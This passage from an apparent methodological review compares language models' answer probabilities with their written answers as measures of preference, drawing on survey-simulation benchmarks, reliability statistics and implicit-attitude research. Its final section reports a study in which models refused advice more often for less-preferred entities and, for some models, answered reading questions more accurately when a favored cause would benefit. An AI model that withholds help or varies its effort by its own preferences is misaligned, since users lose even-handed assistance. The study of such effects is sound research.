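The first token is even less informative in models that reason before answering. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, in its default mode, gives the marker that opens its reasoning a probability of 0.99965 as the first token, which leaves almost none for any answer. On math problems, a reply typically opens with a word like "First", "Let" or "To", and the probability of that word predicts very little about where the reply will end up. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin with its twentieth most probable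 opener instead of its top one, which was about 50,000 times more probable. The share of correct answers fell only from 87.7 to 85.4 percent.

### Letters that attract probability

A model may favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Suppose a model prefers charity Y to charity X by 0.5 in logits, but also adds 1 to the logit of "A" whichever charity "A" stands for. If X is option A, then A leads by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its probability is 0.62, so the model seems to prefer X. If Y is option A, then A leads by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and its probability is 0.82, so the model seems to prefer Y. Averaging Y's lead over the two orders, −0.5 and 1.5, gives the original 0.5.

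This bias distorts a stated answer just as much if the answer is only a letter, because the model draws the letter from the same probabilities. The bias makes the two measures disagree when the model writes a longer reply. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the sample answer "C", "C" was the most probable option letter about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32 percent when they only told the model to start with a letter. With the same sample answer, the choices in its written replies were spread much more evenly. But the sample answer still influenced those choices, since changing it to "A/B/C" moved both the first tokens and the written choices toward A and B.

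Many models have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, and the two tokens can have very different probabilities. Ansari adds the two probabilities and warns that scoring only one token gives a wrong result that looks plausible.

### How post-training concentrates probability

When a model is asked for a random number, no answer is better than another, so an unbiased model would give every number in the range the same probability. Ansari computed the exact probability of every number in several ranges for 15 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after post-training. Post-training made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs.

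The change can be extreme. Ansari measures unevenness by total variation distance, the share of the probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

For the numbers 1 to 30, the distance between the model's probabilities and an even spread is 0.135 for the base version of gemma-3-4b and 0.966 for the post-trained version, out of a maximum possible 0.967. If the reply begins with "Answer: ", the post-trained model gives the number 17 a probability of 1.000. Decoding settings explain little of this unevenness, since discarding improbable tokens typically added only about 0.035 to the distance.

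Post-training also leaves patterns that the base models lack. Excluding the ends of the range, base models picked multiples of ten about as often as they would by choosing uniformly at random, while post-trained models almost never picked them. But the models did not all move toward the same number. The probability of 17, for example, rose in ten of the pairs and fell in five.

A model can assign nearly all the probability to one next token without having anything like a firm attitude. Here the answer 17 has a probability of 1.000, but the choice is arbitrary and gives no reason to expect the model to favor 17 when it does anything else. This weakens the comparison between a model's answer probability and the speed of a voter's reply in the 1986 election study, where attitudes expressed quickly predicted the vote better.

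Concentration can also produce a gap between the two measures. If a model were asked to write down the chance of each number, it would presumably put one in thirty for all of them. Its written percentages would then be equal even though its answer probabilities were completely concentrated, and neither would be evidence of a hidden preference.

### Describing a group or answering for it

When a model writes "70 percent of retired people would choose A", the claim is about retired people. It may be correct even if the model itself chooses B whenever someone asks it to pick. Liu and colleagues build their study on this distinction. They call the probabilities of the option letters the "behavior distribution", because these determine which letter the model gives, and the written percentages the "knowledge distribution", because they express the model's knowledge of a group.

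They tested three models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. To compare how spread out the distributions were, they used normalized entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log n

where n is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all are equal. With four options, 95 percent on one and the rest split evenly gives 0.18, while a split of 50, 25, 15 and 10 gives 0.87. The survey's human respondents averaged 0.77.

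| Model | Entropy, letter probabilities | Entropy, written percentages | Different top answer, no country named | Different top answer, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.85 | 32% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 39% | 38% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 44% | 40% |

(The entropies come from the prompts that named no country.) The last column averages 37 percent, the paper's main figure.

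The letters come from a prompt about one respondent and the percentages from a prompt about a whole group, but that difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement. If a model predicts that 40 percent of Mongolians will choose A and 35 percent will choose B, it should also predict that a typical Mongolian will choose A. But the written percentages are so flat that the leading options must often be nearly tied, so a small error in either measure can reverse them. The 37 percent figure counts a reversal of 40 to 35 the same as one of 90 to 5, so it probably overstates how far apart the two distributions are.

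The written percentages matched the survey results better, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 out of 1, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the letters. The advantage came from the shape of the distributions, since the top answers were hardly any closer to the most common human answer. By this score, Mongolia was the second-best match for OLMo's written percentages among all countries and regions, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so a perfectly even distribution, which contains no knowledge, scores 0.863 there, compared with OLMo's 0.888.

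In the airport study, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama models of different sizes gave their highest percentages to the same five destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases. Their percentages can't all match what travelers do, which is another reason to be careful with the word "knowledge".

To get one distribution with the advantages of both, Liu and colleagues take a weighted average:

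D = w × (letter probabilities) + (1 − w) × (written percentages)

The weight w on the letter probabilities is chosen to keep the mixture D close to the written percentages, with a penalty whenever D's top answer isn't the most probable letter. In the paper's sample question on the importance of family, the letter probabilities for A to D are 0.21, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.04, and the written percentages are 40, 35, 15 and 10. Any w above about 0.10 moves the top answer from A to B. With w = 0.2, the mixture is 0.36, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.09, which puts B first but otherwise roughly follows the written percentages.

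Across six models and three collections of survey questions, the mixture agreed with the most probable letter 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the written percentages alone. But its distance from the human answers rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. The weights ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on questions about books to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on American political and social questions.

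It's a sensible way to simulate a survey, but the 95.6 percent "behavioral consistency" score is easy to misread because the paper defines behavior as the next-token distribution itself. The letter probabilities would therefore score 100 percent, and adding them to the mixture is bound to raise its score. The experiment doesn't test whether either distribution predicts the advice a model gives or any other separate action.

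### Doing a task and answering questions about it

The best-known argument for reading probabilities comes from linguistics. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to test a model on English. One is to check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the question perfectly would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities in both tests.

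Hu and Levy tested six models on four tasks: predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Each task had one direct version and three that asked about the language. Models nearly always did at least as well on the direct version as on the others. The further a task and its wording were from plain word prediction, the weaker the correlation between the direct results and the others. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

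Hu and Levy read probabilities in both conditions, even for the replies to their questions, and varied the task. The paper therefore doesn't compare probabilities with stated answers, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that probabilities are better. The result supports measuring a model's knowledge of language by having it use language, but it doesn't show how to read the reply to a given question.

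Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, followed this up by testing models of different sizes and at different stages of training. The gap between results from direct probabilities and from questions about language was smaller in larger models and in those trained for longer. They compare this to research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question, even if they have the ability being tested. On this account, much of the gap that Hu and Levy found arises because small models find the question difficult, and the gap should matter less for today's much larger models.

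The researchers also measured answers to the same questions in two ways. One question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the answer that comes to mind first is $3. The researchers either let the model write an answer or checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Models did better when measured by their probabilities, and the difference was again largest for the less capable models.

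Some of that advantage comes from an easier test. A model passes the probability test if it gives the right answer a higher probability than one tempting wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer 0.02, the tempting one 0.01 and all other answers a combined 0.97 passes, but it will almost always write something wrong. Hu and Frank acknowledge that a forced choice demands less precision, and they cite a 2024 study by West and colleagues in which models were better at writing answers than at choosing among them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

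Results are also mixed on whether token probabilities or stated confidence better predict whether a model's answer is correct. Thelwall and Yang cite a 2024 study of health questions by Gu and colleagues, in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated probabilities, especially for smaller models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, in which stated confidence matched accuracy better than token probabilities did.

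Hu and Levy suggest that sentence probabilities might reflect what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, while replies to prompts might reflect performance, the use of that knowledge under particular conditions. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that a model's mistakes reveal gaps in its knowledge because its next-word probabilities follow from its weights and the preceding text, whereas a person who misreads a sentence can recover given more time. Hu and Levy answer that a model's probabilities for one text may contain information that the model fails to use when a question comes in another form, and that examples in the prompt or written reasoning can correct this failure.

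If a model's letter probabilities favor one charity and its written reply favors another, a researcher can't judge the two measures against a correct answer the way they could with grammar, where "the keys are" is correct. They can only test which measure better predicts something else the model does.

### Why written percentages predict people better

Several studies have found that written percentages are the better choice for assistant models, but these studies tested how well each measure predicts people's survey answers, not the model's own behavior.

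Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human responses, from political surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles, and tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people choosing each option. For every post-trained model on which they compared the two methods, written percentages did better than token probabilities, usually by a lot. The score compares a model's distance from the human answers with that of an even spread:

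S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, even))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even spread scores 0. The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, which keeps the score stable when human answers are nearly even. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Many post-trained models scored far below zero when the researchers used the models' token probabilities.

A model can score below zero even when it favors the more popular answer. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes to a question and 30 percent say no, so an even spread is 0.20 away from their answers. A model with letter probabilities of 0.95 for yes and 0.05 for no is 0.25 away and scores −25. If the same model writes "60 percent yes, 40 percent no", it is 0.10 away and scores 50.

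The letter probabilities are better than the written percentages at predicting what the model itself will choose. Asked the same question many times at temperature 1, the model will say yes 95 percent of the time. The letter probabilities predict this exactly, while the written percentages are off by 35 points. The letter probabilities are still worse at predicting people's answers, because the model is more one-sided than the people are.

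The benchmark also compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered them where opinion was most divided. When the researchers grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, the correlation between disagreement and improvement was −0.94. They attribute this to post-training making models better at following instructions but narrowing the range of their answers. However, they used token probabilities for the base models and written percentages for the post-trained ones, so the comparison changes both the training and the method of measurement.

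*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from language models. Ten open models were given descriptions of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany, and they produced 32 million simulated answers. Making the model pick one valid option worked best for predicting individuals, and having it write percentages worked best for predicting groups. The probabilities of the first token did poorly at both.

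One of the eight methods helps explain why. It starts the reply with "My answer is" and then reads the probabilities of the valid options. Compared with reading the first token, this reduced the distance from the real results for groups of German voters by 0.12 for the 2017 election and 0.20 for 2025. Written percentages reduced it by 0.22 and 0.30. More than half of their advantage in Germany could therefore come from the first-token method reading the probabilities at a poor point in the reply, rather than from any benefit of writing percentages. But in the American surveys, adding "My answer is" didn't help.

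Ahnert and colleagues say they want to simulate human responses, not evaluate the model. Hu and colleagues are less careful about this distinction at one point. Their models predicted people's opinions and self-descriptions better than people's choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, and the paper presents this as large-scale evidence of a gap between values and actions in language models. But both scores measure how well a model predicts people, and a model that predicts people's gambles poorly could still gamble exactly as it says it would.

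## Reliability: whether each measure gives the same result twice

A measure that gives a different result each time can't predict much, so researchers need to know how reliable answer probabilities and stated answers are before comparing how well they predict what a model does. A measure can be reliable in one way but not in another.

### What can be repeated

Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the people tested. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* writes it as a ratio:

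reliability = σ²(trait) / (σ²(trait) + σ²(state))

Trait variance comes from lasting differences between people, and state variance comes from whatever changes between measurements. If trait variance is 4 and state variance is 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The result depends on what the researcher repeats. Internal consistency is the extent to which several questions about the same thing agree when someone answers them on one occasion. Its usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) applies to simulated surveys:

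α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σⱼ Var(Yⱼ) / Var(Σⱼ Yⱼ))

where k is the number of questions and Yⱼ is the score on question j. When the questions agree, their sum varies much more than the separate scores would suggest. Two questions that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6 have a sum with a variance of 3.2, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3.2), or 0.75.

Test-retest stability is the correlation between scores on two occasions, which may be minutes or years apart. A researcher can also reword the question or reorder its options and check whether the score changes. This check matters little for a sorting task with fixed instructions but a great deal for a language model.

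### How noise hides a relationship

Random error in either measure pulls their correlation toward zero, which psychologists call attenuation:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the behavior)

If a preference and a behavior truly correlate at 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the researcher observes a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. The preference then seems to explain about 6 percent of the variation in behavior, when it really explains 25 percent.

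Attenuation can make one way of reading a model look better than another even when both reflect the same preference. Suppose a model's probability of choosing A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of questions. The variance of those probabilities is 1/12. Sampling a single answer to each question adds an average variance of 1/6, and averaging n answers reduces this to 1/(6n), so the reliability of the stated answers is n/(n + 2). If the true correlation with some behavior is 0.5 and the researcher measures the behavior without error, the results are:

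| Measure | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One stated answer per question | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Average of five | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Average of twenty | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Answer probability | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The entire difference between the rows is sampling noise.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation from an observed one. The average correlation of 0.10 between Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores and behavior would become 0.20 if both measures had a reliability of 0.5. Unreliability could therefore have halved the correlation, but even the corrected figure would explain only 4 percent of the variation in behavior.

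The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a model tends to pick the letter "A" in both the preference question and the scenario used to test it, the shared bias can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

### Why the IAT changes from one occasion to the next

Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled published estimates and found an average internal consistency of 0.80 for the IAT, from 257 results, but a test-retest correlation of 0.50, from 58. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* interprets these figures to mean that about 80 percent of the variation in scores on one occasion is systematic and about 50 percent lasts from one occasion to another. The 30-point difference comes from differences between people that are consistent within one occasion but have changed by the next.

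Questionnaires give more stable scores than implicit measures. In two studies reported in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017), scores correlated over time at 0.54 on implicit measures and 0.75 on matching explicit ones, although both kinds of measure had similar internal consistency.

In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), Edouard Machery counts low stability among the reasons to be pessimistic about indirect measures of attitude. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva reply in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?* that he confuses stability with internal consistency. Low internal consistency means that a score is mostly noise. A score with high internal consistency and low stability may accurately measure something that changes, just as an accurate thermometer can give different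 readings on different days. They argue that a score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) reflects whatever thoughts the situation has brought to mind, so it should predict behavior poorly after a delay and better in the same setting. To support this, they cite a 2008 study by Gschwendner and colleagues in which scores became more stable when the test included images or words from a relevant context.

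This defense is coherent, but it loses much of the test's appeal, because a passing state is of little use for predicting what someone will do next month. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* argues that the IAT's defenders don't hold to it. Greenwald and Lai's own review treats test-retest reliability as a limit on the test's validity, which makes sense only if the attitude is supposed to last. Part of the instability is ordinary noise. *Implicit attitude measures* tested people on four occasions two weeks apart and found that scores were more stable after correcting for inconsistency between items.

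Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) asked which parts of a person's performance on the race IAT are stable. They used six datasets with 2,036 participants who had taken the test twice, and fitted a model that explains correct and incorrect key presses as the result of several processes. They also checked how accurately the model could estimate each process, which they call recovery, by simulating responses from the fitted values, refitting the model to those responses and correlating the new values with the originals.

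| Process | Stability between occasions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the correct key | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Associating White people with good | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Associating Black people with bad | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Overriding an association | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Guessing | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The ability to find the right key was the most stable process, and the associations that the test is supposed to measure were much less stable. A second model of the same data gave similar results, with stability of 0.44 to 0.49 for accuracy and 0.23 for associations. Elder and colleagues can't tell whether the associations really change or the test measures them too noisily. The time between tests ranged from a single browser session to two years and made little difference to the stability of the associations. This is evidence against slow drift, but the associations could still shift from hour to hour.

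An effect can be strong even when its measure has low stability. Sripada (2022), in *Whether implicit attitudes exist is one question*, compares the IAT with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a printed color word. Nearly everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, both in the first test and in a retest weeks later. But the people who slow down most in the first test are often not the ones who slow down most in the second. If the effect is about the same size for everyone, the ranking mostly reflects noise.

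The same thing can happen with language models. If twenty models all strongly prefer the same charity, small errors will change their order from one test to the next, even though their preference is clear. The same questions might give a very reliable ranking across many pairs of charities within one model. A reliability figure therefore describes a measure used on a particular set of people, models or options. *Are we capturing individual differences?* makes this point about tests of social ability.

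### Asking a model the same question again

An answer probability barely changes when it is measured again with the same prompt and weights, apart from the variation that some hosted services introduce. Stated answers vary because the model samples them, and they vary much more in some models than in others.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer as each of 340 survey respondents ten times. Reliability across the runs was 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both survey items tested, but for GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.60 on one item and 0.77 on the other. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) repeated a panel of 30 simulated respondents twenty times per model. Reliability ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87.

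In that study, 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded 0.78, a published figure for people who take a survey twice. The paper concludes that most models are at least as reliable as a person surveyed again, but the comparison favors the models because time passes before a person's second survey, and their mood or opinions may change. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest reliability" because rerunning a model on the same input captures only sampling noise. The measured reliability also depends on the temperature, and greedy decoding can bring it close to 1 without providing any more information about the model's preferences.

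For a model, the nearest equivalent of a new occasion is probably a new context, such as a different system prompt or a different conversation before the question. Asking again within one conversation isn't enough, because later answers depend partly on earlier ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the strength and source of this influence vary between models, post-training releases and system prompts. This influence can also inflate Cronbach's alpha, because a model that answers ten questions in one conversation may continue a pattern it started with the first. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this.

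### Changing the order or the wording

An answer probability can repeat exactly and still depend almost entirely on how the researcher lists the options. In a small experiment, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gave a model 32 yes/no cases twice, once with A for yes and B for no, and once with the letters swapped. In 27 of the 32 cases, the swap changed which answer was more probable. Picking letters at random would produce about 16 such reversals, so the model was mostly following the letter or its position. A second prompt format produced 19 reversals. The most probable first token was always "A" or "B", so the reversals can't be explained by the model not having started to answer yet.

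Low reliability is sometimes partly due to the scale. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how far a user's opinion shifts a model's answer on each of many items. When the shift was measured as a change in probability, OLMo-3 7B Instruct's results across items agreed closely between two wordings of the opinion (0.92) but not between two orders of the answers (−0.01). When the researchers used log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the agreement between orders stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 over successive stages of post-training.

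A probability near 1 has little room to rise. Suppose a user's opinion adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer. If the answer's probability was 0.50, it rises by 0.23 to 0.73. If it was 0.95, it rises by 0.03 to 0.98. Reordering the answers changes which items start with a probability near 1, and so changes which items seem most affected, even if the opinion adds the same amount to every item's log-odds. Log-odds largely avoid this problem, and for a choice between two letters they are the difference between the two logits. Researchers who look for small preferences in answer probabilities should probably use log-odds routinely.

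Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the main direct comparison of the two measures in *Look at the Text*, a follow-up to *My Answer is C*. They gave four assistant models MMLU exam questions and told them to reply with a single letter. They then introduced typos, swapped letters or words, or shuffled the options, and recorded the answer each time from the first-token probabilities and from the written reply. They used greedy decoding so that the replies would not vary through random sampling. To measure how much the answers changed, they computed the entropy of the shares of runs that gave each answer, shown here in bits and not divided by its maximum. Four identical answers give 0, a three-to-one split gives 0.81 and an even split between two answers gives 1. In the table, mismatch is how often the first-token answer differed from the written one.

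| Model | Mismatch | First token, word swap | Written answer, word swap | First token, options shuffled | Written answer, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were more robust than answer probabilities for every model except Mistral, and shuffling the options caused the most changes with either method. Mistral's first token usually is its answer, so much of the difference for the other models probably comes from reading the probabilities before the model has begun to answer. That may not explain the whole difference, because the probabilities became only slightly more robust when the researchers read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, which often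 opens with "Answer:".

They also tested PriDe, a method that estimates a model's bias toward particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. For the two models with mismatch above 50 percent, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected probabilities.

This finding is based on small models from 2023 and 2024 answering exam questions. A model that knows the right answer is likely to choose it again when the options are reordered, but a choice between two charities has no right answer to keep it stable. The finding therefore supports caution about first-token readings more than it supports a general ranking of the two measures.

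Sampling more answers doesn't reduce errors caused by wording and order. If changes of wording and order add half as much variance as the real differences in preference, the reliability of an answer probability across wordings is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however precisely the researcher measures it. Averaging over four wordings, if their effects are independent, raises the reliability to 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.89. A researcher with a fixed budget would usually do better to use several wordings a few times each than one wording many times.

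### Keeping refusals apart from preferences

A measure can also look unreliable because a model sometimes declines to answer. Suppose a model chooses charity A in 80 percent of the answers it gives under either of two wordings, but answers the first wording 90 percent of the time and the second only 45 percent. If we count refusals in the total, it chooses A 72 percent of the time with the first wording and 36 percent with the second, although its preference hasn't changed.

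Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, deal with this in an adaptation of the IAT. The model sees a word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and has to pick the pairing that contains the word's category. Some blocks use stereotyped pairings and others reverse them. The researchers first estimate how often the model gives a valid "A" or "B", and then, among valid replies only, how much accuracy drops when the pairings go against the stereotype:

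ΔP = P(correct | stereotyped pairings) − P(correct | reversed pairings)

Without the first stage, refusals can look like bias. If a model sorts words correctly in 95 percent of the trials it answers in both kinds of block, but refuses 2 percent of the stereotyped trials and 12 percent of the reversed ones, counting refusals as errors gives accuracies of 93.1 and 83.6 percent. The apparent effect of 0.095 comes entirely from the refusals.

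In the experiment, all three models gave valid replies more than 98 percent of the time, so the correction made little difference. For gender and careers, ΔP was 0.086 for Claude Sonnet 4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.026 to 0.173. It was 0.017 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for GPT-5, whose interval included zero. The researchers gave each model each word once in each kind of block and didn't vary the wording of the prompt. The results can't show whether the differences between the models would appear again in a second run or with a rephrased prompt.

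### Precise and still wrong

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, show how consistent a current model can be without being accurate. They had 16 models predict how people had answered 961 survey questions and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of real respondents:

worth = V / G

V is the variance of one randomly chosen person's answer and G is the model's squared error, both averaged over the questions. If 60 percent of people say yes to a question and 40 percent say no, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts an even split has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. On questions like this one, the model would be worth 24 respondents, because a random sample of 24 people would have the same squared error on average.

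The researchers ran four of the models twice with identical prompts, and the errors in the two runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. When they reworded the prompt, the correlations were 0.82 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.86 for GPT-5.6-luna, 0.93 for GPT-6.1-sol and 0.94 for Claude Fable 5.2. The last two, which are the stronger models, were therefore nearly as consistent across wordings as across repeat runs, at least for this kind of question and the one alternative wording tested.

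Averaging predictions doesn't cancel such consistent errors. Averaging two equally accurate predictions multiplies their worth by 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The worth doubles if the errors are uncorrelated, but rises by less than 3 percent if the correlation is 0.95. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate of the 16 models and made nearly the same errors every time, yet it was worth only 23 respondents. Combining all 16 models raised this to 25. The two best models' predictions were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results, so agreement between them was poor evidence that either was right.

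Bang and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-9B's stated percentages with its next-token probabilities, which they averaged over two orders of the options. They rescaled both with constants fitted to other surveys, which corrected overconfidence and the tendency to underestimate answers like "don't know".

| Worth in respondents | As given | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 5.7 | 6.5 |
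| Next-token probabilities | 3.9 | 7.0 |

Predicting an equal share for every option was worth 4.4 respondents. The stated percentages were better before rescaling, and the probabilities were better afterward, but only by half a respondent, which is too little to mean much. The two methods' errors correlated at 0.84, so switching methods changed this model's errors about as much as rewording the prompt changed those of the less consistent models. As in the other survey studies, both methods were predicting people's answers, not the model's own actions.

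A procedure can give consistent scores without measuring what it claims to measure, as Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) points out about the IAT. The post-trained model that kept giving 17 as its random number gave a perfectly repeatable but arbitrary answer. Contreras also found a questionnaire that models answered reliably but that barely predicted their behavior. Agreement between questionnaire items can disappear when it is measured from the probabilities of the text a model generates.

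## Whether stated preferences and self-descriptions predict actions

What people say predicts what they do much better when the question and the behavior match in target, action, context and time. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) reviewed the research and found that attitudes predicted behavior strongly only when at least the target and the action matched. This correspondence principle helps make sense of the evidence that language models' stated answers predict some actions almost perfectly and others not at all.

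### From general attitudes to specific ones

*From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) recounts the discouraging results that led to the principle. In the early 1930s, when many Americans were hostile to Chinese people, LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 250 establishments, and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere later wrote to the same places, and 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. In 1937 Corey measured attitudes toward cheating with a highly reliable questionnaire and found that they correlated with actual cheating at 0.02. By 1969 Wicker had reviewed 42 studies and found that attitudes generally correlated with behavior at only about 0.15.

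A poor match between the questions and the behavior probably explains part of this. LaPiere's letter asked about Chinese guests in general, but the staff had dealt in person with one particular couple, who were accompanied by LaPiere. Other researchers had used attitudes to religion to predict church attendance. In a 1979 study by Davidson and Jaccard, use of the birth control pill correlated at 0.08 with general attitudes to contraception and at 0.57 with a more specific attitude. A later meta-analysis of eight studies that deliberately varied the match also found that specific attitudes predicted specific behaviors better than general attitudes did.

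People's attitudes leave much of their behavior unexplained, even when the question closely matches the behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, estimates an average correlation of 0.41 when the behavior's difficulty and the social pressure are both average, and a weaker one when either increases. If a study of language models reports a correlation above 0.9, it's worth checking whether the "behavior" is just the same question reworded.

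### Advice, refusals and effort for a favored cause

Slama and colleagues found that five models' preferences among 72 entities correlated strongly with their donation advice. After measuring the preferences, they had a user say, in a separate conversation, that they had won $1,000 in the lottery and wanted to donate it to one of two entities, and ask which to choose. The researchers did this for every pair and ranked the entities in the same way as for the preferences. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

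The wording of the prompts makes this less impressive. The preference question asks which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world", not which one the model likes. Like the $1,000 question, it offers two names, asks for only a name in reply, describes the choice as subjective, and ends with a sentence for the model to complete. Most people who give money away want it to do good, and nothing in the $1,000 prompt suggests that this user wants anything else, so the two questions should usually have the same answer. The $100,000 prompt even tells the model to give more to the more useful entities.

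Slama and colleagues also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single reply, as a second measure of preference. This ranking correlated with the one from pairwise comparisons at 0.91 to 0.92. The donation advice matched the pairwise ranking slightly more closely than this second ranking did, although the comparison isn't exact because the format and the number of entities differed. It seems fair to treat the advice as a third way of measuring the same preference.

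The result is still somewhat useful, because people do ask models where to give money, and the models could have picked arbitrarily or differently in each conversation. Answer probabilities could not predict much better, since the figure is already 0.98. But the result doesn't show how well the preference would predict longer advice to a user who has described their own priorities.

The other tasks involve the same entities but different actions. In most of the study, the researchers avoided refusals by having each reply begin with a statement of compliance. To study refusals, they left this out and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. They also gave models questions from BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about passages. The user promised to donate the prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly. The table gives each action's rank correlation with preference. For refusals,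 a positive number means that the model refused more often for entities it ranked low.

| Model | Donation advice | Refusing to advise | Accuracy on reading questions | Refusing reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

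(The paper doesn't name the models. A and B come from one company and the others from a second.)

Preferences predicted refusals to advise quite well, but perhaps because some entities are controversial rather than because the models avoid helping causes they dislike. Controversy might both lower an entity's ranking and make a model reluctant to comment on it. The reasons models gave fit this explanation. When models C, D and E refused, they cited a need for neutrality 27 to 30 percent of the time for the least-preferred quarter of entities, but only 1 to 2 percent for the most-preferred quarter, where they nearly always called the choice a personal decision. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause, though the cause may not matter to someone who only wants to predict refusals.

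These correlations are also for totals over more than 400 queries per entity. For a single query, the two entities' preference scores together explained 5 to 31 percent of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the model. Predicting which entities a model will often refuse to discuss is much easier than predicting whether it will refuse the next request.

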